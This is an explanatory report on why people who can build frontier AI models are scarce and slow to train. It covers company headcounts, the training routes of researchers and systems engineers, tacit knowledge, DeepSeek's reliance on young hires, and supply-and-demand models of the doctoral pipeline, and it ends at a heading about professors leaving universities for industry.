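# Frontier AI talent: why it is scarce, slow to train and mobile, and what that means for policy

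## Who builds frontier AI models, and how few can

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, which write text and computer code, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on their own. Only a few companies build them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) lead in the United States, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are some months behind. To join them, a company needs chips, electricity, data, and people who know how to turn these into a working model.

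People are a smaller expense than computing. Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026 and $8.945 billion, nearly three times as much, on computing and infrastructure, according to its stock-market filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The gap is probably widening. *Leading AI companies*, a data page from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, puts Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion.

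A company can order chips and power from suppliers, though delivery may be late. To get people who have already trained a large model, it has to either train its own staff, which takes years, or hire experienced people away from a rival.

### One training run

Meta's training of Llama 3, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), is among the best documented large runs. Frontier runs have grown since then and companies publish less about them, but the division of labour below still roughly applies.

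Researchers start with the architecture (how the network's layers connect and pass information along) and the data. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. Researchers decide how much of that text should be web pages, code or mathematics, and what to exclude. Data engineers then build the pipelines that collect the material, clean it and remove duplicates.

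Nobody can try the full-size model first, because the trial would eat the budget. So researchers train many small models and extrapolate. The computation in a run is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens it trains on. The largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which makes about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The trials from which Meta worked out the right size used at most 10²² operations each. The researchers were therefore betting on a curve that they had extended by a factor of about 3,800.

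That bet succeeded, but many others fail. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, or may harm it, and there is never enough computing time to test every idea on a mid-sized model. The skill of choosing which experiments deserve the computing time is called research taste. People mostly learn it on the job, along with much of the other know-how that never gets into papers.

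Once the design is settled, the work falls mainly to systems engineers. The model is too big for one chip, so they split it across thousands and write the code that lets the chips exchange partial results many times a minute. The chips have to stay in sync, so one failed chip can halt all the others. Meta, which used up to 16,000 chips, counted 419 unexpected interruptions during one 54-day period, about one every three hours, and hardware faults caused most of them. The cluster still spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training, because engineers had automated most of the work of finding faults and restarting from a saved copy.

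Some faults are harder to diagnose than a dead chip. When the model's prediction error suddenly jumps, the cause could be a bug, a bad batch of data, a chip that returns wrong answers, or a setting somebody chose three weeks earlier. Finding the cause takes people who understand both the mathematics and the machines, and they have to do it while the whole cluster sits idle.

The main training run produces a model that continues text, which is not yet much use. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The model first learns from examples of good answers, then attempts tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds (reinforcement learning). Companies need people to build these tasks. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, reviewed the companies' hiring pages in March 2026 and found Anthropic recruiting for one team that builds practice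 environments in bulk and another that makes very realistic, long ones. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 27 open roles in human data, meaning work such as labelling examples for the model to learn from. Alongside this work, staff test the model for ability and danger. The company's leaders decide whether to release it or send it back.

AI agents now do much of the work in each stage. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up. These were already the parts of a run that the fewest people could do.

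### Builders and everyone else who works in AI

Two kinds of worker matter most in building frontier models. Elite researchers come up with the ideas and run the experiments that improve the models. Systems engineers make training work across many thousands of chips, and later make it possible to serve the finished model to customers. Some people do both jobs well, but a company short of one kind usually cannot fill the gap with the other, since even a brilliant theorist may never have debugged a network of 16,000 chips.

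A much larger workforce around them applies AI, and public debate often treats the groups as one. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, counted only people who design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI systems. They found about 519,000 in the United States for March 2026. CSET's older definition, which took in whole occupations, gave nearly 28 million. That figure also included people who use AI tools in other jobs and people whose tasks AI may change.

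Their method also shows why job titles are a poor guide to who builds AI. They trained a classifier to identify AI-building jobs from the duties listed in advertisements, then multiplied the share of such advertisements in each occupation by the number of people employed in it. Building AI was part of the job in 94 percent of advertisements for machine-learning engineers but only 52 percent of those for data scientists, so counting all data scientists would include nearly as many people who don't build AI as people who do. The method's weak point is its assumption that people already in a job do the same mix of work as the advertisements describe. Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly for AI roles.

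Even 519,000 is far too high a count of the people who build frontier models, because most of those it includes have never worked on a frontier training run. It covers engineers who adapt small models for insurance companies, for example, and some of the project managers on their teams.

### What the companies' headcounts say

Total headcounts are easier to find than technical ones. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, as EconoTimes reports from the filing. OpenAI had about 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Tetley (2026), citing a *Financial Times* story based on two unnamed sources. Even with lawyers and sales staff included, the two headcounts together are equal to only about 2 percent of CSET's 519,000.

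Job openings give a rough indication of how many of those employees do research. Denain and Hutcheson report that in March 2026 research made up 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31 and 28 percent. If each company's staff had the same mix as its vacancies, Anthropic would have about 640 researchers and OpenAI about 315.

Those two numbers are crude, and probably too low. Vacancies show only the people a company still needs, and the sales share had risen sharply within a year (at Anthropic from 17 percent), so existing staff must lean more towards research than the vacancies do. One advertisement can also lead to ten hires or to none, and companies may recruit their best researchers without advertising. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a post in the personal newsletter Lindsay's Newsletter, found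 only seven research vacancies across ten named research teams at OpenAI. It gave three possible explanations: the company was recruiting privately, the teams were full, or the company had turned from research to products. Systems engineers must be added to the two numbers, since companies usually list them under engineering. A rough guess is that each company has from several hundred to perhaps two thousand people who work directly on making models.

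In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were still well behind Google DeepMind in staff, according to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub*. But DeepMind's headcount is harder to compare, because many OpenAI employees do support work that Google staff outside DeepMind do for Google, and some of Google's AI work also happens outside DeepMind (notes to Epoch AI's *AI companies*).

Public figures for the Chinese companies are even scarcer. Epoch AI left Alibaba out of its database for lack of data. The best substitute is the list of names on a model's technical report. DeepSeek's report on R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025, lists about 200 names. Meta's Llama 3 paper lists more than 500, and Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000.

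Those author lists are not comparable measures of team size. Google's is fifteen times as long as DeepSeek's, though the work was comparable, because Google gave credit more generously and had to fit its model into far more products. Meta's rule was to name anyone who had worked on the project for at least a fifth of its length. DeepSeek includes people who have since left and marks them as such. Author lists are still useful because everyone on them, including systems engineers, had some part in a real model. But they don't show which twenty people the project could not have done without, and some companies don't publish one.

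### How many people could lead such work

The Blaze quotes Naveen Rao, who sold the model-training company MosaicML to Databricks in 2023, as saying that "only a couple hundred people in the world" have the deep expertise to train cutting-edge models. His estimate deserves some weight because he has hired such people and competed for them, but it is an impression, and nobody has a list to check it against.

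Whether Rao's figure is plausible depends on what "train" means. It could mean being able to take charge of one of the stages described above. If a dozen companies worldwide work at or near the frontier and each has 15 to 25 such people, the total is 180 to 300, close to Rao's figure. Both inputs are assumptions, chosen to show what the figure would require. If "train" means doing useful work on a frontier training run under someone else's direction, a couple of hundred is far too low, since the DeepSeek, Meta and Google author lists together contain more than 3,500 names.

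Researchers usually count AI talent using papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Its 2025 meeting accepted 5,823 papers with 25,677 authors, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which treats those authors as the elite of the field. The think tank MacroPolo began this series of counts, and its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* explains that it chose NeurIPS because the conference is selective (it accepted about a quarter of submissions in 2022), the names and employers are public, and the count can be repeated every few years. MacroPolo used acceptance rather than citations because survey articles attract easy citations and some groups of authors cite one another to raise their scores. It also counted a narrower elite, the 955 researchers whose papers were chosen for oral presentation in 2022.

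NeurIPS authorship, though, is a much better measure of the pool from which frontier AI companies recruit than of the people who already build their models. It includes doctoral students on their first paper and specialists in theory that has little to do with language models. It leaves out people at the leading companies who have stopped publishing because their employers keep the results secret, and many systems engineers, whose best work is code rather than papers. MacroPolo does not claim that its count shows who can build frontier models. It notes the dispute over whether elite researchers or a large engineering workforce matter more to a country, and does not take a side.

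Career profiles are a better indicator of seniority. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, reviewed the staff of Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up led by David Silver, who used to head reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind. It could verify four or five people as senior researchers by its criteria, one of them only a probable case, and nearly all were from the founding team. This suggests that senior researchers are few even at a company that exists to do research. But the count depends on what people post about themselves, and on whether a title such as "staff research scientist" means the same thing at different companies.

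### Stock, flow and scarcity

Every figure so far is a stock, the number of trained people at one moment. A flow is the number who join or leave in a year. Next year's stock is this year's plus those who join, minus those who leave. A single company can have a very fast inflow, as Anthropic did when it grew more than fivefold in 21 months, but a researcher who moves there from OpenAI does not add to the world's stock. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 people in the world can lead a large training run, 30 more learn to each year, and none leave. If ten companies each want ten more leaders within the year, at least 70 of those 100 vacancies will stay open or be filled from a rival, which then has a vacancy of its own.

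Talent is scarce, as the term is used here, when employers offering the going rate of pay cannot quickly find more people able to do the work. Having few qualified people does not by itself create a shortage. Very few people can tune a cathedral organ, for example, but very few are needed. The definition refers to the going rate because a company that offers double can nearly always get the person it wants, but mostly by leaving another employer short. It includes "quickly" because universities and companies could train many more people in ten years.

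Scarcity in this sense varies greatly between jobs, even within one company. Nothing suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic struggles to find sales staff, their largest category of vacancies, but some technical jobs at OpenAI appear to have been advertised for years. In August 2026, *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page from the small job-alert service FirstIn, listed an advertisement for an engineer in collective communication (the code through which chips exchange results) that had been open for 2.3 years. Another, for an alignment researcher, who works on making models behave as intended, had been open for two years. This could indicate a shortage, but OpenAI may also keep these advertisements open to hire repeatedly, and may have hired a dozen people through each.

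## How researchers and systems engineers are trained

An employer who has been unable to fill a job for two years could train someone instead. How long that takes depends on what the person must be able to do. Learning to do useful work on a frontier model under someone else's direction takes much less time than learning to lead a whole stage of its development, but people who discuss AI talent often confuse the two. Many people who build frontier models never did a doctorate, and no doctorate teaches anyone to run a training job on 16,000 chips, yet people also tend to treat the doctorate as the measure of both abilities.

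### The researcher's route

A future researcher usually spends about four years on a first degree, learning linear algebra, probability and programming. The degree does not have to be in computing. Among people who earned computer science doctorates in the United States in 2024, 41.5 percent had a bachelor's degree in the same broad field, according to *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, a table from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' yearly survey of new doctorate recipients.

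In the same table, the median time to finish a doctorate is 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme, 6.8 years from the start of any graduate study, and 8.0 years from the bachelor's degree. The median age at the end is 30.4. The longer figures include master's degrees, which 70 percent of these people had, and any years spent in ordinary jobs, so 5.7 years is the fairest figure for the doctorate itself. The AI boom has hardly changed this figure, which was 5.8 years in 2022 according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics.

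A doctoral student learns from an experienced supervisor how to choose a problem, run experiments and work out why most of them fail. Most of this work uses only a few chips. Frontier companies also test their ideas on small models first, so the practice is relevant, but the student never has to decide whether a small result justifies a very large run.

Those decisions come in the next stage, when trainees work under experienced colleagues. A new researcher typically gets a bounded task, such as finding out whether a change to the data mixture helps, and then watches a senior colleague decide what to do with the answer. Researchers develop research taste by repeatedly guessing, seeing the result and hearing why the guess was wrong. No statistical agency measures how long this takes.

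### The systems engineer's route

Systems engineers do not need a doctorate, and many start work after a bachelor's degree or a one- or two-year master's. But the best place to learn is a large cluster in daily use, and few employers have one.

Meta's figures for Llama 3 suggest why a small machine is a poor substitute for a large cluster. Training was interrupted 419 times in 54 days on about 16,000 chips, or roughly once for every 2,060 days of running a single chip. At that rate, a university server with eight chips would be interrupted about once every 258 days. A student who ran the server continuously through a 5.7-year doctorate would see about eight interruptions, as many as Meta's engineers saw on an average day. This calculation assumes that faults rise in proportion to the number of chips. If anything, it overstates how many the student would see, because a single machine has no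 network between machines to fail.

Some problems don't show up when training on only eight chips. Meta's engineers found that training slowed by 1 to 2 percent around midday, when hotter air made the chips run slower. They also found that thousands of chips pausing or restarting together could swing the data centre's power draw by tens of megawatts.

A cluster like Meta's costs nearly half a billion dollars at roughly $30,000 a chip, excluding the building and the network. So most systems engineers learn the work at a large technology company, at a supercomputing centre or in finance. Public money could buy bigger clusters for universities, though hardly on this scale. DeepSeek's engineers had an unusual advantage. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that financed the company, already had 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of a July 2024 interview with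 Liang Wenfeng, who founded both.

DeepSeek's job advertisements suggest how much experience an employer wants. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company opened 150 engineering posts, aimed mainly at people with two to ten years in the industry. But many of these posts are for the kind of server software that any big internet company needs, and a good engineer from Alibaba or Tencent could move into them without any experience of training runs.

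| Stage | Researcher | Systems engineer |
|---|---|---|
| First degree | About 4 years | About 4 years |
| Graduate study | 8.0 years from first degree to doctorate, with 5.7 on the doctoral programme (US medians) | None, or 1 to 2 years for a master's |
| Work before leading others | No survey; a few known cases suggest about 3 to 6 years | No survey; DeepSeek mainly sought 2 to 10 years' experience for its senior engineering posts |

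### Know-how that papers leave out

People who learn on the job acquire much tacit knowledge, know-how that passes between people who work together and that papers do not fully convey. The standard study of it, *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), followed British physicists trying to copy the TEA laser, a high-pressure gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The laser cost only £500 to £2,000 with its ancillary equipment, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

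In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed the people in each, and later those at the North American laboratories where the technique originated. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using only written sources, including unpublished drafts and internal reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on somebody from one. Collins mapped twelve links through which the know-how travelled, four of which involved a person moving for a long period. He later reported that learning from a go-between who had never built the laser didn't help.

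In one case, the written version misled people. One laser model needed electrodes with a particular curved shape, and its builders passed on the equations for the curve along with the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One laboratory could not manage this and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British group made a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group made one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

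Part of the difficulty was secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", and other physicists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. Often, though, the builders didn't know which details mattered. Everybody thought the inductance of one laboratory's transformer was insignificant until a visitor with long experience saw that the laser depended on it. This distinction matters for AI because a researcher who changes employer can give away a secret in one conversation, but can pass on tacit knowledge only by working alongside new colleagues for some time.

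The study was small and covered one device, and physicists had written the early articles mainly to claim priority. A much fuller article later gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that set out to follow it still began by telephoning the people who wrote it.

AI companies keep many things secret. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, the hardware and the training method. But companies that publish more have also described problems that they could not explain. Google's 2022 report on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, describes about twenty sudden jumps in the prediction error during training. The engineers went back to a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data, which worked, though they only partly understood why. Bad data alone did not explain the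 jumps, because the same batches caused none when the engineers fed them to the model from a different saved copy.

Meta had similar trouble training its OPT model in 2021 and 2022, and it published the training log. Staff restarted the run by hand at least 35 times over two months because of hardware failures. When the error began to climb out of control, they lowered the learning rate (how much each step changes the model) and resumed from an earlier copy. A new engineer can learn from the log what they did, but it is harder to learn from it when to do the same while an expensive cluster sits idle.

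Software is easier to copy than physical equipment. A file works the same way in Hangzhou as in California, and companies such as DeepSeek give away their models along with much of the code. Liang's explanation for this fits Collins's findings rather well. In the interview ChinaTalk translated, he says DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing because its lasting advantage is the know-how its staff build up together. He thinks technology has no secrets, but that copying it takes time and money.

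He has an obvious interest in praising his team, but he gives a concrete example. A young DeepSeek researcher thought of a new design for attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others. The idea came from the researcher's own interest in how such designs had evolved, and a team then spent months getting it to work. The new design cut the memory that attention needs to between 5 and 13 percent of the usual amount.

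### The burden of knowledge

Tacit knowledge would slow training even in a field that never advanced. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008), the economist Benjamin Jones gives a reason to expect training to get slower over time. Everyone is born knowing nothing and learns at a limited speed, so as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can respond by studying for longer, or by learning a narrower field and relying on colleagues for the rest.

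He writes the cost of an innovator's education as

E = (b × D)^ε

where b is the breadth of the field the person sets out to master, D is the depth of knowledge in it, and ε is a positive number that sets how fast the cost rises with the amount learned. If D doubles and nobody is willing to spend longer in education, b has to halve. The work then needs bigger teams, because each member covers less of it.

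To test this, Jones used American patents from 1975 to 1999 and found the ages of about 55,000 inventors through a website that listed people's birthdays. Among those who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. The average team grew from 1.73 inventors to 2.33. People who invented alone became about 6 percent less likely per decade to switch fields from one patent to the next.

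Surprisingly, Jones found that the average age at first invention was about 29 in nearly every technology, however much earlier work its patents built on. He argues that people avoid fields that demand more education without paying more, so education evens out across fields, and people specialise more where there is more earlier work to master. Team sizes did differ, with an average of 2.91 inventors on drug patents and 1.41 on patents for amusement devices. The similarity in ages is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because counting only ages 25 to 35 pulls every average towards 30, though Jones found much the same with other age ranges. He also warns that the inventors whose ages he could find were not a random sample.

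The delay is longer for major discoveries. Jones (2010), in *Age and Great Invention*, found that the average age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors produced their noted work rose by six years over the twentieth century. They started later as the century went on, and did not make up for it by producing more in middle age.

The narrowing does seem to have happened in AI. Some model reports list hundreds or thousands of names, as one would expect where nobody can master the whole job. The argument for longer study is weaker, because the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, dates only from 2017 and displaced much of what earlier specialists in translation and speech had spent years learning. A student can now skip most of that. The burden is probably heavier for systems engineers, who need to understand chips, networks and operating systems as well as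 the model. Even in Jones's data, people in their twenties contributed, since the average inventor was 29 at the time of the first patent.

### Frontier work by newcomers

DeepSeek is the best test of whether training has to be slow, because for its first two years it hired almost nobody with experience. In a 2023 interview quoted by Fortune (2025), Liang said that hiring experienced people suits a company with short-term goals, but that experience matters less in the long run. A year later he described the people behind the V2 model as mostly recent graduates of top universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, and people a few years out of university.

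Figures on DeepSeek's researchers support his claim. labindex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), which summarizes a press article, reports an analysis of 172 researchers who contributed to three generations of DeepSeek's models, up to V3 and R1. More than 70 percent were under 30, and more than 70 percent had no doctorate. The account is second-hand and doesn't explain how the ages were determined, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. But they would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion that mostly young people built R1, a model close to the frontier when it came out.

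Some prominent researchers at American companies also had little formal training or experience in the field. Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT paper in 2018, had only a bachelor's degree. ChinaTalk also cites the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown's remark that Sholto Douglas was already among the most important people behind Google's Gemini after only a year and a half in the field. These cases are famous because they are unusual, and nobody keeps a record of the bright young people who joined a laboratory and achieved little.

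Residencies are better evidence about ordinary recruits. A residency pays a newcomer to work beside a laboratory's staff for a fixed period. Google Brain, which later became part of Google DeepMind, started a one-year residency in 2016. OpenAI's lasted six months and took people from other fields, such as physics. Anthropic has paid fellows to spend several months on research projects, mentored by its staff. A company would be unlikely to pay newcomers for six months if they needed five years to become useful. But residents are strong candidates to begin with, so six months is the time it takes to retrain a good physicist who has already spent years in education.

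The same caution applies to DeepSeek, which chooses from the best graduates of a very large country. *DeepSeek on hiring spree* (Xu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company told applicants it "never sought geniuses" and that its philosophy was to "let newcomers take on the most core and important tasks directly". The company was still not easy to join. *梁文锋不需要天才* ("Liang Wenfeng doesn't need geniuses"; 闫, 2026) describes a 34-year-old engineer, once on Huawei's programme for young prodigies, who failed his second interview with an interviewer he guessed was born around 1998 or later. The article also quotes a recruiter's view that, for DeepSeek, mature experience may be baggage.

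DeepSeek's newcomers also had unusually good conditions for learning. Besides the chips, they had Liang, who attends every team's meetings and whose role labindex compares to an academic supervisor's. The company also tries to limit assigned work to half of employees' hours and lets researchers spend the rest on their own projects when there is computing to spare, according to leaked minutes of an investor meeting discussed in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. A company that hired the same graduates but gave them neither chips nor guidance should not expect the same results.

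Since then DeepSeek has moved somewhat towards hiring experienced people. None of the 150 posts it opened in September 2026 was in research (Tao, 2026, *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications*). Cui Tianyi, who runs the team that turns DeepSeek's models into agents, said that anything in computing becomes far more complex as it grows, and that the old systems might not carry the load. One group of recruits will work on the platform that hosts many thousands of isolated environments for agents to practise in. Much of that work is new, and according to the advertisement there are no ready answers to copy (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek再度大规模招人*, "DeepSeek is hiring on a large scale again"). Even so, Cui invited recent graduates to apply and said he would relax the experience requirement for outstanding candidates.

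### How long it takes to be able to lead

With good selection and supervision, a newcomer can be useful within months, or at most a year or two. Learning to lead is the only stage that the evidence shows to be slow, and that evidence is limited.

The careers of two people who left DeepSeek give a rough estimate of how long training takes. *DeepSeek无人创业* ("Nobody from DeepSeek starts a company") (冯, 2026) reports that Luo Fuli became head of Xiaomi's AI model laboratory in November 2025, and that Guo Daya, a core author of R1, became one of the heads of agent work at ByteDance's Seed laboratory in April 2026. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, so Guo can have spent at most about three years there. Luo took her master's degree in 2019 and worked at Alibaba before DeepSeek, so she went from university to running a laboratory in about six years. Three to six years is much less than the decade or more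 that a first degree and a doctorate take together, but it may be too low as a general estimate. These are two of the most successful people from a very selective company, and a rival short of leaders may give out the title early.

DeepSeek has not tried to turn many newcomers into leaders. Its research team of more than a hundred has only two levels, Liang and everybody else. This may be a matter of taste, but it means that the company's success is good evidence of what young researchers can do under an experienced leader, and much weaker evidence of what they could do without one. A core group has also stayed. Researchers at the Hoover Institution found 31 people who were authors on all seven of DeepSeek's main papers. Their median citation count was about 1,200, compared with 681 for all DeepSeek authors.

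Learning to lead the development of a model takes longer, partly because there are fewer chances to practise. A person can write code for chips every day, but can see a flagship model through from first design to release only as often as the company makes one. DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024 and V4 in April 2026, or about one generation a year. At that pace, someone who should see three generations through before leading a fourth would need about three years, regardless of ability or teaching. Three is an assumption, and some people will need fewer. Companies that train models more often can offer more practice, and newcomers can learn something from other people's failed runs. Even so, excellent graduates hired today will be useful well before more than a few of them can be trusted to lead.

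## Why supply follows demand years late

A company that trains its own recruits, as DeepSeek did, can have useful staff within a year or two. A country that wants many more researchers usually waits longer, because the people who finish training this year started it years ago. If S(t) is the number of trained people in year t, then

S(t+1) = (1 − d) × S(t) + E(t − L)

where d is the share who leave the work each year, E is the number who start training in a year (counting only those who will finish), and L is the length of the training in years.

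The table uses illustrative numbers for a country with 5,000 trained researchers, 4 percent of whom leave each year. For some time, 500 people a year have started a six-year training. At current pay, employers want 5,000 researchers today, and that number grows by 30 percent a year, so after six years it is 4.8 times as large. The table compares keeping the intake at 500 with doubling it to 1,000 today and holding it there.

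| Year | Researchers wanted | Supply, intake of 500 | Gap | Supply, intake doubled today | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 10,985 | 5,864 | 5,121 | 5,864 | 5,121 |
| 6 | 24,134 | 6,629 | 17,505 | 6,629 | 17,505 |
| 7 | 31,374 | 6,864 | 24,510 | 7,364 | 24,010 |
| 10 | 68,929 | 7,514 | 61,415 | 9,397 | 59,532 |

Doubling the intake does not increase supply for six years, and it narrows the gap by only 2 percent in year seven. Closing the gap in year seven would require about 25,000 people to start training today, fifty times the usual number. Even if the doubled intake continued forever, supply would level off at 25,000, only slightly more than employers in the example want by year six. At that level, the 4 percent who leave each year equal the 1,000 who arrive.

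The result depends heavily on the assumption that demand grows by 30 percent a year, which could hardly last ten years without pay rising and employers making do with fewer people. If demand grew by 5 percent a year instead, an intake of 500 would leave the country about 630 researchers short in year ten, and an intake of 1,000 would leave it with about 1,250 too many. Whoever sets the intake today has to guess how fast demand will grow.

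### Booms and gluts

The labour economist Richard Freeman's *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976) studied American engineers from 1948 to 1972, when students seemed to keep misjudging the job market. In a cobweb model, a shortage of engineers raises their pay, which draws more students into engineering. These students take about four years to graduate, so pay stays high in the meantime and attracts more large classes. By the time they have all graduated, there are too many engineers. Pay falls, fewer students choose engineering, and a few years later engineers are scarce again. The model is named after the pattern these swings trace on a supply-and-demand diagram.

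Whether the swings fade depends on how strongly pay reacts to class size and enrolment reacts to pay. Suppose a graduating class 10 percent above normal lowers starting pay by 5 percent. If each 1 percent change in pay moves enrolment 1.6 percent in the same direction, the next class will be 8 percent below normal and the one after it 6.4 percent above, and the swings will die out. If each 1 percent change in pay moves enrolment 3 percent, the next class will be 15 percent below normal and the one after it 22.5 percent above, and the swings will keep growing.

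Freeman's approach held up fairly well on later data. A Virginia Tech thesis, *Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market*, repeated his analysis and extended it to 1986. The model still tracked enrolment closely. Research spending and engineers' starting pay relative to that of other graduates influenced enrolment most.

The cobweb model's weak point is its assumption that students judge a career by what it pays today. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, agreed that enrolment responds strongly to career prospects, but concluded that students look forward. Their model, which QuantEcon's *Rosen Schooling Model* sets out, also has a stock of engineers, a yearly intake and a fixed number of years in school. They tried assuming that students go by current pay, past pay, expected future pay, or a mixture of past and future pay. Their conclusion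 implies smaller swings than in the cobweb model, as the National Academies noted in an account of their work. A student who sees packed first-year lectures can work out that many engineers will graduate together, and can choose another subject.

Other studies leave the question partly open. *Cobweb versus rational expectations models* found that the cobweb model fitted data on schoolteachers almost as well as a model in which people forecast sensibly. The theoretical paper *Cyclical Occupational Choice in a Model with Rational Wage Expectations* showed that booms and gluts can occur even when people forecast sensibly and change occupation freely.

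The disagreement may matter less for AI than it did for engineers, because foresight only helps when demand is predictable. A student who began a doctorate in autumn 2020 and took the median 5.7 years finished in mid-2026. ChatGPT came out two years after that student started. Very few people in 2020 could have predicted what AI companies would want in 2026, however sensibly they reasoned.

### More graduates, fewer entrants

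American universities are awarding more computing doctorates while admitting fewer doctoral students. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, a yearly survey of North American computing departments, compared departments that reported in both 2024 and 2025. Doctorates rose by 14.4 percent, from 1,790 to 2,048, while new doctoral students fell by 12.8 percent, from 3,419 to 2,982. The new graduates came mostly from the large classes admitted in the early 2020s, and the association expects the smaller classes to reduce the number of doctorates in the early 2030s.

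Doctoral classes have shrunk despite a rise in applications. Among 63 departments that the Computing Research Association tracks, doctoral applications from international students rose from 15,469 in 2022 to 29,071 in 2025, and domestic applications rose from 4,444 to 6,419. Some of the increase may come from the same people applying to more places, but departments with far more applications and a smaller intake are not short of candidates. This is a problem for applying the cobweb model to doctorates, because the model assumes that students' choices determine the intake. In practice, departments decide how many students to admit, and they need money to support them. In physics, funding uncertainty and visa problems contributed to a fall in first-year graduate enrolment, according to APS News' *Enrollment in US physics graduate programs declined in fall 2025* (2026). The same causes probably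 affected computing.

Undergraduates fit the cobweb model better. In autumn 2026, enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4 percent at four-year colleges and 10.4 percent at graduate level, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Graduate enrolment had already dropped 14.0 percent in autumn 2025, according to the Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026). The 2026 figures may change, because only about 46 percent of institutions had sent in data (Palmer and Knott, *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*, 2026). Some students have also moved to neighbouring subjects. The Clearinghouse's *Changing landscape of postsecondary education* reports that data science and data analytics had nearly 80,000 students by autumn 2025 and were growing.

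Mehran Sahami, who chairs Stanford's computer science department, told MarketWatch (2026) that the decline there was due to layoffs at large technology companies and a belief that AI will write more of the code. Both are reasons to worry about a career as an ordinary programmer, and have little to do with companies' demand for people who can train frontier models. But the two careers usually start with similar degrees, so a slump in junior programming jobs now could leave frontier companies with fewer graduates to choose from in the 2030s.

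Universities react late too. Dartmouth College planned a $200 million building expansion for computer science in 2018, during a boom. The number of students declaring the major peaked at 263 in 2021, the year before the building opened, and had fallen to 212 by 2026. Teachers at several universities told MarketWatch that their departments had rushed to hire around the peak in 2023 and now have more instructors than they need.

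People with doctorates in AI itself are a small part of these totals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows 442 new AI PhDs taking jobs in industry, academia or government in the United States and Canada in 2024, up from 362 in 2022. The number going to industry rose only from 280 to 288, while academia's rose from 79 to 145, so industry's share fell from 77 to 65 percent. The report also counts about 6,000 American doctorates related to AI software in 2024, using a much broader definition that includes fields such as computer programming and applied mathematics.

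It may be too early to treat the falling share as evidence against a "brain drain" from universities, as Stanford HAI does. The Computing Research Association's survey, which is also the source of the AI figures, shows that industry's share of all computing doctorates from American universities fell from 63.1 percent in 2022 to 54.8 percent in 2024, then recovered to 61.4 percent in 2025. If AI followed the same pattern, the swing towards academia has already partly reversed. The data are also incomplete, since on average only 73 percent of American departments respond to the survey, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025).

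### Professors who leave for industry

A company that hires a professor gets an experienced researcher at once, but the university may train fewer or weaker students for years afterwards. New graduates' first jobs are a poor guide to whether universities are losing faculty.

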